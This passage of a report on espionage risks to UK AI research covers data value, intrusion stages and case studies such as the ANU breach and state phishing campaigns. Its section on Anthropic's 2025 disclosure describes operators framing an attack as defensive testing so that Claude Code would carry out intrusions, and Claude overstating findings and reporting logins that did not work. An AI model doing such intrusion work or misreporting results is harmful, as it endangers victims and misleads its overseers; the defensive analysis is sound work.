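A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose a spy knows that a certain man volunteered, the month and year of his birth, and the month in which he had a particular operation. If half the volunteers are men and their births fall evenly over thirty years, about 694 records share his sex and his month and year of birth (500,000 ÷ 2 ÷ 360). If one in 5,000 of those men had the same operation in the same month, the spy should expect 0.14 other matches (694 ÷ 5,000). A single match is therefore probably the right man, and the spy can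 read the rest of his record. A spy who doesn't know whether the man volunteered would need more facts, because most men his age didn't, so a match would more likely be a coincidence than the right man.

UK Biobank replies that it knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their cooperation. The Guardian identified one, but she had given the newspaper details of her medical history. This offers some reassurance about journalists and academics, but little evidence of what an intelligence service could do, since it may already have such details from other thefts and would not announce its success. The committee complained of a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the risk and has asked for outside research.

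New copies of UK Biobank data should become harder to make. Collins, in *UKB-RAP* (2026), promised phased access from September, with no downloads of results at first. The date slipped, and in mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the NHS bodies that control the health records, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The Independent quotes a senior NHS official as saying that only researchers in countries approved by NHS England will have access to the GP records that UK Biobank is due to add.

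None of this retrieves the old copies. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that holders need to monitor data after they approve access, and that international collaboration is not the core problem. But a state can't get the link between a record and a name by applying for access. UK Biobank encrypts that link and lets very few staff see it. It is probably the most valuable thing the charity has for a spy.

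### Models, code and results

A state that steals a model's weights saves the cost of training and can experiment on the model for as long as it likes. If a UK group has trained a model to spot disguised vehicles, for example, an army with the weights can test camouflage patterns against it until one works.

The weights may also reveal training data, because a model can reproduce examples it has memorised, especially rare ones. UK Biobank's committee saw a "reasonable prospect" of this with models trained on its participants' records. A group that secures its patient data but emails the weights to a collaborator may therefore be sharing some of that data too.

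Model weights lose value at very different speeds. General-purpose models become outdated quickly, since open models have been catching up with closed ones on hacking tasks in four to seven months. A specialised model keeps its value longer if it depends on data that nobody else can collect. For example, a rival can't easily reproduce a model trained on fifteen years of scans from one hospital, even if the method is old. Such a model is worth stealing, though that doesn't show that anyone has stolen one.

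Training code records choices that a paper may leave out, such as how the group cleaned its data and how quickly it let the weights change. Records of failed experiments are often even more useful. Suppose a group tried twenty designs, each of which took 1,000 hours of computing, and only one worked. A thief with these records can go straight to the design that worked and save 19,000 hours. This advantage shrinks as the field adopts new methods, which in AI can take less than a year. Few journals publish failed experiments, so the records may stay secret long after the paper comes out.

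Unpublished results keep their value until the paper comes out. A thief can publish them first, apply for a patent, or redirect a laboratory towards an approach they suggest is promising. The theft may be hard to prove, because independent groups often reach the same result within weeks of each other.

Stolen findings about weaknesses in AI systems can be useful to a state immediately. A security researcher might discover a prompt that makes a widely used model ignore its safeguards, or a way to corrupt a model by planting a few false documents in its training data. Researchers often tell the developer privately and wait for a fix before they publish. Until then, the attack works, the public doesn't know about it, and the details are in someone's email. The finding loses most of its value once the developer fixes the fault. Some faults have no known fix, so secrecy is the only protection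 until someone else finds them.

### Partners' secrets, correspondence and accounts

Research groups also hold material that belongs to other organisations. A chip designer may lend a university the specifications of an unreleased processor, which a foreign competitor could use until the product goes on sale and perhaps for a chip generation afterwards. A bank may supply examples of fraud that its systems failed to catch, and these would help a state that steals from banks, as North Korea does.

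The AI Security Institute is a special case because it gets early access to companies' models. Even if the weights never leave the company, an intruder might be able to query an unreleased model through a tester's account. The institute's test reports also list what the model can do and where its safeguards fail. Information about a model's abilities is most valuable before release, when competitors can still adjust their plans. Details of safeguard failures stay valuable until the company fixes them, which may be well after release.

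Many AI academics advise the government. Their mailboxes may contain draft advice on export controls, a procurement decision or the British position in a negotiation. A foreign government that read the draft of an export ban could tell its companies to buy before the ban began. That advantage would end when the ban was announced, but the emails would remain useful because they show who trusts whom, who has fallen out with the department and how each person writes. An attacker could use these details to write a convincing message later. Most people never clear out their mailboxes, so a break-in today may also expose what they wrote ten years ago.

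Staff records help a state recruit or pressure people. A university's personnel files can include passport scans, home addresses, visa papers, salaries and grievances. An intelligence officer could search them for a researcher with a grudge, or one with parents in the officer's country. The AI Security Institute has hired technical experts from top companies and universities, so its staff list alone would identify people who know how several AI developers work. Addresses and salaries go out of date in a few years, but family ties and old disciplinary cases remain useful.

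Login details are as valuable as the data and systems they give access to. The sellers on Xianyu apparently needed only a colleague's account to reach half a million medical records. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but by then an intruder may have copied the files or set up another way in.

A stolen login can also give a thief free computing time. A state that has trouble buying advanced chips might want to train its models on a British supercomputer, but a large training run would occupy hundreds of chips for days, and administrators and other users waiting in the queue would probably notice. Smaller jobs are easier to hide but less worth the trouble. The thief also loses access to the computing time when the university closes the account, whereas copied data remains usable. For most groups, then, the files a login gives access to are more valuable to a foreign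 state than the computing time.

### The objection that academics publish everything anyway

Many academics would say that this catalogue exaggerates the problem. Universities exist to publish, and a foreign ministry that wants to know what a British AI group has discovered can wait a few months and read the paper. According to Infosecurity Magazine, journals often reject submissions if the data and code aren't made available, which leaves even less to steal. The published literature is also large. A review described in Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* found more than 9,100 peer-reviewed sources on AI security alone since 2020.

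Finished methods are worth little to a foreign state once they have been published. If a group has released a new way to train image classifiers, with working code, a spy gains nothing by stealing the same code. The log of failed attempts might save some time, but skilled engineers can usually get a published method to work without it. Some groups release everything soon after they finish it, so they have little secret science to protect.

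It fails completely for personal data. A hospital does not give a university patients' scans to publish, and the contract normally forbids it. The pressure to publish makes matters worse here, because researchers trying to share their code exposed UK Biobank volunteers' data. It also fails for partners' secrets. The paper may describe how well a model ran on the chip designer's new processor, but it won't include the processor's specifications.

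Most academics who object that their research is published anyway are probably not thinking of correspondence, staff records or passwords, which would never appear in a journal. A group that publishes all its results can still employ someone whose mailbox contains a draft of next year's export rules.

Early results are the hardest to rank because they will eventually be public. If the paper is due in three weeks, a thief gains three weeks. If the group is waiting for a patent lawyer or a slow referee, the thief may gain a year, which is a long time in AI. An attack that researchers have reported to a developer but not yet published also loses value with time, since a state wants to use it before the developer fixes the flaw. Model weights are worth stealing only if the group withholds them, and readers can then learn from the paper how good the withheld model is.

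China, the most capable state, seems to have little need for much of Britain's general academic AI research. Its companies now lead in releasing open models, and a laboratory that can build those would learn little from a doctoral student's training code. This is less true of Iran and North Korea, which have weaker AI industries. Even China can't use technical skill to replace some of the material British groups hold, such as patients' scans or a minister's correspondence, though its laboratories can train better image classifiers than most British universities.

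### Ranking one laboratory's holdings

One simple way to rank the items on the list is to score each from 1 to 5 for how useful it is to a state, how secret it still is, and how hard it would be for a state to get lawfully, then multiply the three scores. Multiplying makes sense because a low score on any one of them removes most of the reason to steal the item; for example, a useful file is not worth a break-in if it is already public.

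The scores below are invented. They are for the group from earlier that trains a model to spot early dementia in hospital scans, which in this example also holds confidential design files lent by a scanner manufacturer. Each calculation lists usefulness, then secrecy, then difficulty. The right-hand column shows the scores after the group has published its paper, code and weights.

| Holding | Before the paper | After the paper |
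| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained weights | 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 |
| Patients' scans and diagnoses | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 |
| Manufacturer's design files | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 |
| Draft paper | 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 | 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Professor's mailbox | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 |
| Code and log of failed runs | 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 |

The draft starts at 4 for secrecy because co-authors and referees already have copies. The scans score 4 for difficulty because a foreign hospital might be able to arrange a joint project. The code keeps some of its score after publication because the log of failed runs stays private.

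The weights rank first before the paper is published. If the group releases them with the paper, they drop to fifth, and the scans, the design files and the mailbox take the top three places with their scores unchanged. If the group publishes the paper but withholds the weights, the weights might score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and rank third, because rivals could now build something similar. A group that withholds its weights therefore still has to guard them after publication.

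Small differences between the scores mean little. If the group had given the weights a 3 for usefulness, their score before publication would have been 75, level with the design files and below the scans. A score of 100 also doesn't mean twice the danger of 50, because the scales only put things in order. The fall after publication is much more reliable, because changing any one score by a single point would not bring the published weights or the published paper close to the scans.

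The source of the data can matter as much as publication. UK Biobank offers approved researchers brain scans with the faces blurred. If the dementia group had used those, a state could apply for the same scans through one of its own hospitals, and other copies might already be in circulation. Secrecy might then fall to 3 and difficulty to 2, for a score of 24. The lower score would not make a theft any less harmful to the volunteers, because the method measures only what a state would gain by stealing from this group. A group therefore also has to consider what a theft would do to the people in the data, and it may well decide to guard the scans most closely whatever the score.

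The table has no row for passwords because a password's score depends on which of the listed items it gives access to. The doctoral student's supercomputer account is worth 100 while the unpublished weights are stored there. Once the weights are public, the account is still worth 80 if the student has left working copies of the scans on the machine, and otherwise should be worth very little.

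## Tracing how an intrusion reaches research data

An intruder who wants the dementia group's scans will often have to start with an account that can't open them, such as an administrator's mailbox, and work towards one that can. This can take days or weeks and leaves traces, so defenders get several chances to stop it.

### The stages of an intrusion

Incident reports divide intrusions into slightly different stages, but most cover choosing a target, gaining initial access, maintaining it, moving between systems, collecting data and exfiltrating it.

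A university can see very little while intruders choose a target. They read staff pages and papers to find out who works on a project, and these visits look like anyone else's. They may also scan the university's internet-facing machines to see what software each one runs. These scans show up in firewall logs, but scans are so common that a single one means little. The Australian National University was blocking about 5,000 intrusion attempts a day in 2019, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Like a diamond heist*.

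An intruder first gains access to one account or one machine. To stay in, they then set up another way in, such as a new account or a program that reconnects to their server whenever the machine restarts, so changing a stolen password may not get rid of them. IT staff can look for accounts that nobody requested and for regular connections to an unfamiliar address. Careful intruders delete logs to hide these signs, but an unexplained gap in the logs is also a sign of intrusion.

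Defenders probably have their best chance of detecting an intruder during lateral movement, when the intruder moves between systems. The intruder doesn't know the network and has to explore it, trying systems that the account's real owner would never try. A doctoral student normally logs in to three or four machines, so an attempt to log in to forty in one night should stand out. Intruders look for passwords in files and network traffic, and for software flaws that give an ordinary account an administrator's powers. AI groups make the search easier when they write the key to a data store into their training code, because anyone who can read the code can open the store.

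To collect the data, intruders find the valuable files and gather them in one place. Researchers routinely do the same before a training run, so an unusual copy of a dataset is easy to miss.

An intruder could exfiltrate the 14-gigabyte model described earlier in about two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Sending one gigabyte a night would take two weeks, but would be much harder to notice on a network that carries terabytes of legitimate research data. Intruders also send files out through email and cloud storage, since a university can hardly block either.

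Some intrusions involve fewer stages. If the first stolen login belongs to the student who prepares the scans, the intruder can reach them without moving further through the network.

### Four routes to first access

| Route | What it exploits at a university | Trace it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spear-phishing | Academics publish their contact details and projects, and expect messages from strangers | The message itself, unless the intruder deletes it, and any program or connection that starts when someone opens it |
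| Fake login page | Researchers log in to many outside services, such as journals and conference sites | A web address that resembles the real one, then a login from an unfamiliar place |
| Unpatched internet-facing equipment | Departments run their own machines and forget some of them when a project ends | Entries in the device's own logs, or settings that nobody remembers changing |
| Supplier or network provider | Groups rely on outside hosting, software and computing | Often just a valid login from a familiar supplier, with better evidence on the supplier's systems |

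Attackers often use spear-phishing emails to bring victims to fake login pages. Security software may catch a malicious attachment because it runs on the victim's computer, but a fake page runs on the attacker's server and puts no malware on the victim's computer. Some fake pages also pass the password and one-time code to the real site and keep the resulting login session, so a code sent by text message may not keep the attacker out. The best-known fake login pages aimed at universities are Iranian hackers' copies of library login pages.

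Intruders can also get in without tricking anyone by email, through unpatched routers, firewalls, remote-access gateways and web servers, which must be reachable from the internet to work. When the NCSC and its allies exposed the three Chinese contractors in August 2025, they said the intruders had had considerable success using publicly known flaws and had not needed secret ones or custom malware. Timely patching could therefore have prevented those break-ins. The NCSC also urged organisations to review their network devices' logs regularly, a job that can easily go unassigned when a department runs its own router.

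An intruder who breaks into a supplier gets whatever access customers have given that supplier. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes how Silk Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, targeted companies that manage administrators' passwords for other organisations. It also warns about machine credentials, the keys that programs use to log in to other programs, which it says outnumber human accounts in companies by more than 80 to 1. AI work depends heavily on these keys because training runs have to fetch data without anyone typing a password. A stolen key can work for months because no person is using it who might notice something odd.

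An intruder on the equipment of a university's network provider can see which systems the university communicates with and how much data passes between them. Encryption protects most of the content, but the university has no log of the spying.

Phishing dominates the survey figures partly because it is easy to notice. A university could report hundreds of phishing emails without knowing that an intruder had entered its systems through a supplier.

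### The Australian National University breach

The best worked example of a suspected espionage case at a university is the Australian National University's (ANU) *Incident report on the breach of the Australian National University's administrative systems*, released in October 2019. UK universities seem not to have published anything comparable. Like many of them, ANU had a lot of old equipment and departments that ran their own servers. The case helps explain how intruders move through a university network, but it is not evidence of how often they attack British ones.

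On 9 November 2018 the intruders emailed a senior member of staff who was away. A colleague checking the mailbox only previewed the message, but according to iTnews' *ANU hackers built 'shadow ecosystem' to stay hidden for six weeks*, that was enough to send the senior person's login details to several outside web addresses. Training staff not to click on links would not have prevented this. The intruders also got into the senior person's calendar and used information from it to write later phishing emails.

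Three days later, the intruders appear to have used the stolen login on a web server belonging to one of the university's schools (Bushell-Embling, 2019, *ANU outlines "shockingly sophisticated" cyber attack*). From there they reached an old server that hosted trial software. ANU planned to retire this server in late 2019, but it was still connected to much of the university's network. The investigators never established how the intruders took control of it, though they suspected a flaw that gave administrator rights.

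The old server became the intruders' base, which ANU's report calls an "attack station". They used it to capture passwords from network traffic. On 21 November they started to map the network, and they sent the results out in three emails through an old mail server.

The attackers wanted access to the Enterprise Systems Domain, the part of the network with the human resources, finance and student administration systems. After more phishing and some password cracking, they broke into the human resources database through a previously unknown flaw. They copied records with software they had written for the purpose, which prevented ANU's logs from recording the details of what they took. They then sent the files out of the university through another compromised computer.

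A routine firewall change at ANU then happened to cut the intruders off from the server they used as a base while they were still erasing their traces from it. Until then they had regularly erased logs, files and entire disks, and the half-cleaned server became the investigators' largest source of evidence.

The intruders spent a fortnight getting back in, this time through an old computer outside the firewall. From a second base, they emailed 40 staff who had privileged accounts, under the heading "New Planning for Information Technology Services". A handful gave away their logins. Others in the IT department recognised the trick, found the new base and shut it down, but they treated it as an isolated incident. This was probably the most damaging mistake in the affair, because they might have discovered the theft months earlier if they had asked how someone came to control a machine inside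 the network.

ANU noticed the original intrusion only in April 2019, when a threat hunt (a search for intruders that doesn't wait for an alarm) turned up suspicious network traffic. On 17 May investigators realised that someone had stolen data, and on 4 June the university told the public. Its vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, said ANU would not have detected the breach without the upgrades it made after an earlier one, according to Times Higher Education's *Personal data seized in Australian National University hack*.

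Accounts differ on how long the intrusion lasted. ANU gives about six weeks, the period when the intruders were mostly active. Open Forum's *Lessons from the ANU cyberattack* gives half a year, roughly the 189 days between the first email and the discovery of the theft. The longer figure is the better measure of how long ANU took to detect the intrusion. When the intruders made at least one more attempt to return in February 2019, nobody at ANU knew they had been there before.

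#### How much they took

In June ANU could not tell which records the intruders had copied, so it assumed they had taken everything in the affected systems, which held 19 years of data on about 200,000 current and former staff and students. The data included bank details, tax file numbers and passport numbers. By October the investigators had worked out a much lower figure from how long the exfiltration had lasted and from incomplete records of the volume of data sent. Millhouse's *Report Reveals Data Breach was “a Diamond Heist”* puts it at about 700 megabytes, or 0.035% of the databases.

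Even that small percentage could include records on many people, because text takes up little space. Spread across 200,000 people, 700 megabytes comes to about 3,500 characters each, which is enough for a name, an address, a passport number and bank details. ANU never established how many people's records the intruders took. More reassuringly, the university's security chief thought that the intruders "didn't get what they wanted" because ANU had interrupted them twice and its database labels were hard for outsiders to understand.

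ANU found no evidence that the intruders opened research files or showed any interest in them, although they had access to much of the research network. The investigators argued that activity there would have left traces, as it did in the human resources system. This is reasonable but not conclusive, given how much the intruders erased. Even if they left the research files alone, it was probably because they were looking for something else, so research groups at ANU had little reason to feel safe.

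#### Who did it

ANU said it did not have the evidence to name anyone, and no government has officially blamed a state. Michael Shoebridge of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought China was the most likely culprit, because it has the skill and because many ANU students go on to work in government. Criminals could also have used the data for identity theft, but investigators found none of it for sale. Espionage fits the facts better than fraud, but state espionage remains suspected rather than proven.

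### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

The ANU investigators thought as many as 15 people had worked on the intrusion round the clock. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that needed far fewer people. The company detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing its activity and banning its accounts.

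The operators had built software to direct Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. After a person entered a target, the software split the intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a login, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The operators' prompts presented the work as defensive testing by a security company, which got around the model's training to refuse to help with intrusions.

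Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work against the roughly thirty targets. People decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins, and what to take. In one example from the report, the AI spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another example, the AI spent two to six hours in a database, copying account details, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the results by intelligence value. A person then took five to twenty minutes to approve the final selection of data to take.

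The group went through all the stages seen in the ANU case, and most of its tools were free programs that security testers already use. But it could work faster and on more targets at once. Claude also reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

#### Doubts about the report

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check for the same intruders. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing defences could detect them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations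 that have agreements with it. A university without such an agreement still had no indicators to check its logs against.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency, asked which tasks the AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. Klein conceded that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and reviewed the output before the system moved on. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the AI. The 80 to 90% figure therefore covers running the attacks but not preparing them.

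A commentary in SC Media pointed out that a "handful" of successes among thirty targets is a rate of only 10 to 17%, which could mean that the defences worked or that the method was poor. But even three or four break-ins may be a good result for the attackers, given how little labour they took.

The same commentary noted that Anthropic had not explained how it identified a Chinese state-sponsored group and that no government had publicly confirmed it. Klein later gave some reasons, though he said he could not disclose everything. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, the targets would have interested the MSS, and the operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. These are the usual kinds of evidence, but outsiders cannot check them. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of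 hacking campaigns, lists the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese spies would use an American model whose developer could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that they were trying out the best tool they could get. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, also thought the campaign looked like an experiment.

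Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* argued that such disclosures have improved the company's reputation. Anthropic's stake in the story is a reason to scrutinise its account more closely, but it isn't evidence that the campaign didn't happen.

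In tests, AI agents have now carried out multi-step attacks without human input, which some sceptics also said in 2025 was not yet possible. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published results from a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models completed all 32 steps in six or seven attempts out of ten, and that Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, did so once in ten. The network was weakly defended and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

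### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers were using frameworks built for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Such a framework searches exhaustively, adjusts at once when something fails and costs little to run. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some incidents caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later.

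The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. This pattern matches the NCSC's earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

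The NCSC's account covers attackers of all kinds, so the rise is not evidence of more espionage. Anthropic (2025) had already described fraudsters using AI to analyse stolen data, steal card details and invent false identities. Being detected matters less to such criminals than to spies, because the criminals can move on if a victim spots them.

A quieter use of AI therefore probably suits states better. Uren describes a group that targets governments in Central Asia. The security company Bitdefender, which calls the group SilkParasite, links it to China with medium confidence. The group had seven programs for controlling victims' computers remotely, five of them previously unknown. Leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys suggest that AI helped write the programs. Two of them had the same overall design but were written in different programming languages, as if someone had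 given an AI system the same specification twice.

This approach makes attribution harder, because investigators have less code to match when a group can easily rewrite its tools. It also helps the group recover faster after it is exposed. Attribution is also harder when groups share tools. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex, the framework that the NCSC named as the most prominent in November, so a university that finds traces of it on a server learns almost nothing about who put it there.

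*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in the NCSC's 2026 annual review, judged that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. For a small research group, the change in cost may matter most, because obscure laboratories used to have some protection when nobody could spare a skilled hacker to look at them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC figure from March 2026 of about £65 for one full attempt at a simulated attack on a large organisation. No public model finished that attack at the time, though the best got more than halfway. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost about £65,000, excluding the wages of the people who build the framework and check the results.

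The advice has become more urgent since November. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had not planted a flaw. The NCSC had already warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Old servers left running, such as the trial server that ANU had planned to keep for another year, may therefore be a greater risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Good practice may still stop most attacks, but many universities will struggle to work that fast.

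## What campaigns against universities and research bodies show

The intruders at the Australian National University apparently left its research files alone. Other state-backed groups have sought scholars' work, opinions or contacts. Three of the best-documented campaigns reached the UK: an Iranian company's theft of university logins, a Russian group's pursuit of COVID-19 vaccine research, and an Iranian group's impersonation of academics at SOAS, University of London. None specifically targeted AI, so how much an AI research group can learn from them depends on what the hackers wanted.

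### The Mabna Institute and library logins

The Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, hacked universities from about 2013 until at least December 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, the institute's founders wanted to help Iranian universities and research organisations steal access to foreign scientific resources. Its hackers, some of them freelancers, targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts. They broke into about 8,000 of them, at 144 American universities and 176 in 21 other countries.

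The UK was one of those countries, but prosecutors named no British university. Boyd (2018), in the MailOnline story *Iranian hackers with links to the Tehran government stole secrets*, put the number at around 20. Neither government's announcement gives a British total, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

The hackers first researched each professor's interests and publications. They then emailed the professor, posing as an academic at another university who had enjoyed a recent article and was interested in several others, which the email linked to. Some of the links led to a copy of the login page of the professor's own university, hosted at a web address very similar to the real one. The hackers wanted the professor to think the session had timed out and log in again. Anyone who did so gave them a working password.

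Prosecutors say the hackers used these passwords to copy about 31.5 terabytes of material from every academic field, including journals, theses, dissertations and electronic books. They served the Iranian government and also sold what they had stolen through two websites. Megapaper sold the documents, while Gigapaper let customers in Iran use a hacked professor's account to read a foreign university's online library.

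The volume of data stolen is a poor measure of the harm. The U.S. Department of Justice does not break it down, and journals that any subscriber can read may well make up most of it. A 14-gigabyte AI model would be less than 0.05% of the total, so a serious theft from one research group could barely change the figure. The $3.4 billion in the announcement is what American universities spent on buying and accessing such material, not the value of the loss, since they still had the material afterwards.

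The British and American governments both blamed the institute. American prosecutors said it ran the university campaign for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns criminal actors based in Iran* gave the NCSC's judgement that the institute was almost certainly responsible and said the hackers wanted both money and technological advantage, but it did not mention the Guard. The case for calling the campaign state espionage therefore rests mostly on the American account, which no court has tested because the defendants have stayed out of the authorities' reach.

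#### The later waves

The phishing continued after the indictment. In August 2018, five months later, the security company Secureworks found more than 300 fake websites and login pages for 76 universities in 14 countries, including the UK. Many of the pages imitated library systems. Because the tactics and some of the servers matched earlier attacks, Secureworks' *Back to School* cautiously attributed the sites to the same hackers.

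In July and August 2019 the hackers targeted more than 60 universities, again including British ones. They sent the emails from university systems they had already broken into, which made the messages look more trustworthy. The fake page saved each victim's password and then sent the victim to the real site, so nothing seemed wrong. By then Secureworks had seen the group target at least 380 universities in over 30 countries, many of them repeatedly. Because of these attacks, some universities had introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

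The autumn 2020 wave is the most informative about the UK, because researchers published the fake addresses. ThreatDown's *Silent Librarian APT right on schedule for 20/21 academic year* (Silent Librarian is another name for the group) lists pages imitating eight British universities: Bristol, Cambridge, Glasgow Caledonian, Kent, King's College London, Lincoln, Queen Mary and York. One of the two Cambridge pages copied Raven, the university's central login, which gave access to far more than the library. Bristol and Cambridge now host the national AI supercomputers, though neither machine existed in 2020. The fake pages prove only that the hackers were trying, and nobody has published how many people at the eight universities fell for them.

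In August 2026 American prosecutors widened the case to 17 defendants, nine of whom had been charged in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) raised the number of foreign universities from 176 to 178. It also listed Iranian universities among the institute's clients, which supports the view that much of the demand was for ordinary academic literature. The US State Department is offering up to $10 million for information on the whereabouts of five defendants. The new charges date the university campaign to the same years as the old ones, so they are not evidence of a new attack on universities.

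### APT29 and vaccine research

On 16 July 2020 the British, American and Canadian authorities accused APT29 of trying to steal vaccine research. According to the NCSC's *Advisory* (2020), the group had targeted organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines in all three countries throughout that year. Before then it had mostly spied on governments, diplomats, think tanks, and healthcare and energy organisations. PoliticsHome reported that the attacks were relatively few and highly targeted, and that the hackers wanted information on supply chains as well as research.

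The NCSC did not name the British targets. The Irish Times' *Russian spies ‘almost certainly’ behind attempt to steal Covid-19 vaccine research* reported that the teams at Oxford and Imperial College London were understood to be among them. This is very plausible, since they ran the UK's two main vaccine projects, but no official confirmed it at the time.

APT29 mostly relied on organisations being slow to install updates. In its summary of the advisory, the University of California, Los Angeles, says the group scanned targets' internet-facing machines for known weaknesses and attacked them with published exploits. It first got in through flaws in Citrix and Pulse Secure remote-access products, FortiGate firewalls and Zimbra email servers. All four flaws were public by the end of 2019. The group also phished for passwords. Once inside a network, it could install WellMess or WellMail, two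 of its own programs that nobody had publicly linked to it before.

It is unclear whether the group got any vaccine research. The NCSC did not say whether the hackers had stolen anything (Fox and Kelion, *Coronavirus*, BBC). Its chief executive at the time, Ciaran Martin, saw no reason to believe they had succeeded, according to Pharma Manufacturing. The security minister, James Brokenshire, said there was no evidence of "any sort of harm" (City A.M., *Government reviewing response to ‘unacceptable’ Russia hack, says minister*). Brokenshire's remark is less reassuring than Martin's, because hackers can copy research without damaging it.

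In May 2021 the NCSC's *Further TTPs associated with SVR cyber actors* reported that APT29 had probably installed another program to keep its access to "existing WellMess and WellMail victims". The group had therefore already got into some organisations. These may not have been vaccine developers, since APT29 also used WellMess and WellMail against other targets around the world.

British officials were more certain about who was behind the cyber attacks on vaccine research than about what the hackers wanted. The UK Foreign Office's *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* put the chance that APT29 belonged to Russian intelligence at 95% or more, and the chance that it was after vaccine information at 80 to 90%. Russia called the accusations "groundless", according to DW's *Russian hackers accused of targeting vaccine research* (2020). In April 2021 the UK and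 US went further, saying the group was part of the SVR.

After it was exposed, APT29 continued its attacks but changed its tools, adopting Sliver, a free program that security testers also use. The group often used a separate control server for each victim, so discovering one intrusion did not expose the rest. It also searched administrators' mailboxes for passwords and information about the network. The NCSC warned that the hackers frequently work through servers in the victim's own country. A university that looks only for logins from abroad would miss these intrusions.

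### The impersonation of SOAS scholars

From at least January 2021, an Iranian group posed as SOAS academics in emails to senior think-tank staff, journalists and professors with expertise in the Middle East. The American email security company Proofpoint, which calls the group TA453, discovered the operation and made it public that July. Proofpoint knew of fewer than ten targeted organisations, and most of the people approached were in the US and UK, according to BBC News' *Iranian hackers posed as British-based academic*.

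The hackers used SOAS as part of their disguise rather than as a target. They sent messages from Gmail accounts in the names of two SOAS scholars, who had nothing to do with them. They also broke into the website of SOAS Radio, an online station based at the university. SOAS (2021) said the site was separate from its official one and the hackers had obtained no personal information from the university. It had fixed and reported the breach earlier in the year, then reviewed the security of similar peripheral systems.

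Proofpoint's *Operation SpoofedScholars* describes how the supposed SOAS fellow invited an expert to an online conference on American security challenges in the Middle East and tried to arrange a phone call. The expert hesitated and insisted on a written proposal, which the hackers supplied. They sent a full invitation and pressed for a video call only after the expert had shown interest. Targets in this campaign who accepted an invitation got a personal registration link to the SOAS Radio site, where a page offered to log them in through Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or another email provider and then captured their password.

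The hackers wanted targets to log in while the hackers were also online, probably so they could test each password immediately. They also asked for mobile numbers, perhaps to attack the phones later. An academic who checked the link would have found a genuine website connected with SOAS, so the usual advice to look for misspelt addresses would not have helped much. Contacting the scholar through the university's staff directory would have exposed the fraud.

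Proofpoint did not say whether anyone gave away a password. It had "high confidence" that TA453 supports the Revolutionary Guard's intelligence collection, because the group's targets and methods fit that work. But Proofpoint could not independently confirm that the group was part of the Guard.

In 2022 TA453 began impersonating two experts in the same email conversation, so that each would vouch for the other. In January 2023 the NCSC warned that the group was still phishing people in British academia, think tanks, politics and journalism.

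### Kimsuky, TA415 and Antino

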